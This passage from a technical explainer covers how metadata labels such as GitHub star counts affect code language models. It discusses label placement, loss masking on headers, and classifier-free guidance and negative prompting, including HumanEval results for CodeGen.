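The results were different when metadata came at the end, as half of InCoder's labels did. Fan and colleagues measured an average of 47.1% with coarse quality scores and 46.8% with fine ones. The model trained with fine scores predicted them accurately, and Fan and colleagues think too much of its training went into this task. Fine topic and format labels did best in this position, at 47.3%. The largest saving was 20% of the training tokens, half the saving from the best labels in front.

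This suggests that coarse bins are adequate for a model meant to predict popularity from finished code. It also counts in favor of InCoder's mixed design, since predicting a label might improve the model even if no user asks for the prediction.

### Labels for short stretches of text

A label can carry much more information if it describes a few lines instead of a whole repository. Castillo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with labels for segments of roughly 256 tokens. Another model detected features in the text from a list of 844 to produce the labels, which a separate part of the network processed. They also spliced the training text so that earlier segments gave fewer clues about later ones, to make the labels more useful for prediction.

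In the researchers' tests, the model followed its labels more closely than a similar model followed written requests, unless the similar model had also been trained on examples of steering. But they estimate that labeling enough text to use each document only once would take about half as much computation as the training itself, while GitHub's star counts need almost none.

### Leaving the header out of the loss

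A model can read a header without learning to predict it. This is loss masking, and *Step 3.5 Flash* switches it on partway through training. For metadata m and text x, the loss before and after the switch is:

full loss = −log p(m) − log p(x | m)

masked loss = −log p(x | m)

The loss included the metadata for about the first 3.8 trillion of the model's 17.6 trillion pretraining tokens, roughly a fifth. After that, the metadata still preceded the text but was excluded from the loss. *Step 3.5 Flash* hypothesizes that by then the model had learned to use the metadata, so training could concentrate on the text. The paper reports no comparison with a model that kept the metadata in the loss throughout.

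The first phase may be unnecessary. The term −log p(x | m) already trains the model to use the metadata, because learning how the text depends on the metadata lowers that loss. The term −log p(m) only teaches it which headers are common. Fan and colleagues masked the loss on metadata placed before the text from the start and still got faster training. NVIDIA's recipe also masks the loss on its headers throughout.

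How much masking matters depends on the field. As an invented example, suppose that a model's loss is 1,000 bits on the code in a file and 50 bits on the repository's name and path. Without masking, the name and path would account for almost 5% of the total loss. A star bin adds at most 2.32 bits on average, or about 0.2%, so masking it would make little difference.

Masking also limits what a model learns to predict. A model trained to predict paths can propose the next file in a project, but one whose headers were always masked gets no direct training for that. Masking the labels at the end of InCoder's training files would have removed its ability to estimate popularity.

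In the closest experiment on code, Singhal and colleagues midtrained a model on recordings of agents at work, once with the output of the agents' tools included in the loss and once with it masked. After identical final training, the model trained with masking solved 37.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.5% for the other. The effect of masking headers is probably far smaller, because a header is only a line or two, while tool output is long and noisy.

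### Amplifying a label

A model that never learned to predict star labels can still rank programs by popularity. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives:

p(m | code) / p(m) = p(code | m) / p(code)

Randomly omitting the metadata trains the model to estimate both probabilities on the right-hand side. One can therefore score a finished program with StarCoder twice, once after a "1000+" stars header and once with no header, and compare the results.

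Classifier-free guidance uses the same ratio to change what a model writes. The technique comes from image generation, and Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to language models. For every token, the model makes one prediction with the header m and one without it. The software then exaggerates the difference by a factor γ:

log p_γ(token) = log p(token) + γ × [log p(token | m) − log p(token)]

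All the probabilities also depend on the code so far, and the software rescales the result to add up to one. With γ = 0 the header has no effect, and γ = 1 is ordinary prompting. Larger values of γ strengthen the header's effect on the output.

In the example with the careful function, the label for over 1,000 stars multiplies the odds of the careful version by three, and each further unit of γ multiplies them by three again. If the choice depends on a single token, the chance of careful code is 43% with γ = 1, 69% with γ = 2 and 87% with γ = 3. Guidance can thus strengthen the effect of a weak label beyond the limit that Bayes' rule sets for ordinary prompting.

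It also amplifies everything else associated with the label. If "1000+" raises the chance of a long licence notice from 10% to 20%, γ = 3 raises it to 56%. Any mistakes in what the model has learned about the label are amplified too, which is especially worrying when the training signal for the label is so weak.

Image models need random omission during training for classifier-free guidance to work. Sanchez and colleagues point out that language models don't, because they routinely handle text with different beginnings. StarCoder is still a good candidate for the method, since its training data included many files with a star label and many without.

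Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on HumanEval with three sizes of CodeGen. They report identical scores throughout for the two larger models, probably because of a copying error, so only the scores for the smallest model, which has 350 million parameters, are safe to use. The table shows these scores in percent at two sampling temperatures, T.

| γ | Pass@1, T = 0.2 | Pass@100, T = 0.2 | Pass@1, T = 0.8 | Pass@100, T = 0.8 |
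|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 11.0 | 22.0 | 7.2 | 29.4 |
| 1.1 | 11.8 | 20.1 | 7.8 | 22.5 |
| 1.25 | 11.4 | 18.9 | 8.3 | 24.9 |
| 1.5 | 10.9 | 18.3 | 8.0 | 26.1 |
| 1.75 | 10.3 | 18.2 | 7.7 | 24.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 21.3 |

A little guidance raised pass@1 by about one point, or one or two more problems solved. At the lower temperature, strong guidance made pass@1 worse than ordinary prompting did, and pass@100 fell at every strength in the table. At a temperature of 0.6, however, γ = 1.1 raised pass@1 from 8.9% to 10.0% and pass@100 from 23.7% to 25.5%.

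Sanchez and colleagues found many problems that the model solved occasionally without guidance but never with it, which is consistent with the usual fall in pass@100. Guidance concentrates probability on fewer programs, so it suits someone who wants one good answer better than it suits a system like AlphaCode, which generates thousands. It also takes two predictions per token, which nearly doubles the computation.

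In these tests, Sanchez and colleagues amplified the whole problem description rather than a metadata header, and they didn't try a star label. Following a description more closely is almost certain to help up to a point, because it says exactly what the program should do. Amplifying "1000+", which doesn't specify the program, could make the code worse if popular repositories are poor examples for the task.

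For stars, the most promising version may be the one that Sanchez and colleagues call negative prompting. It replaces the prediction without a header by a prediction under a header that the user doesn't want:

log p_γ(token) = log p(token | 0) + γ × [log p(token | 1000+) − log p(token | 0)]

Effects that both headers share, such as making the prompt look more like a real source file, cancel in the brackets, so γ amplifies only the difference between popular and unpopular code. Sanchez and colleagues tried this on a chatbot that was given instructions such as to answer sadly. At γ = 3, people judged that the guided answers followed the instruction better than the unguided ones in 75% of comparisons, and the guided answers were just as relevant to the question.

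The same approach would be a sensitive test of StarCoder's star label. An experimenter could run HumanEval with γ at 1, 2 and 3, then swap the two labels and run it again. If the label affects correctness too slightly to see in ordinary prompting, the gap between the two sets of scores should widen as γ grows.
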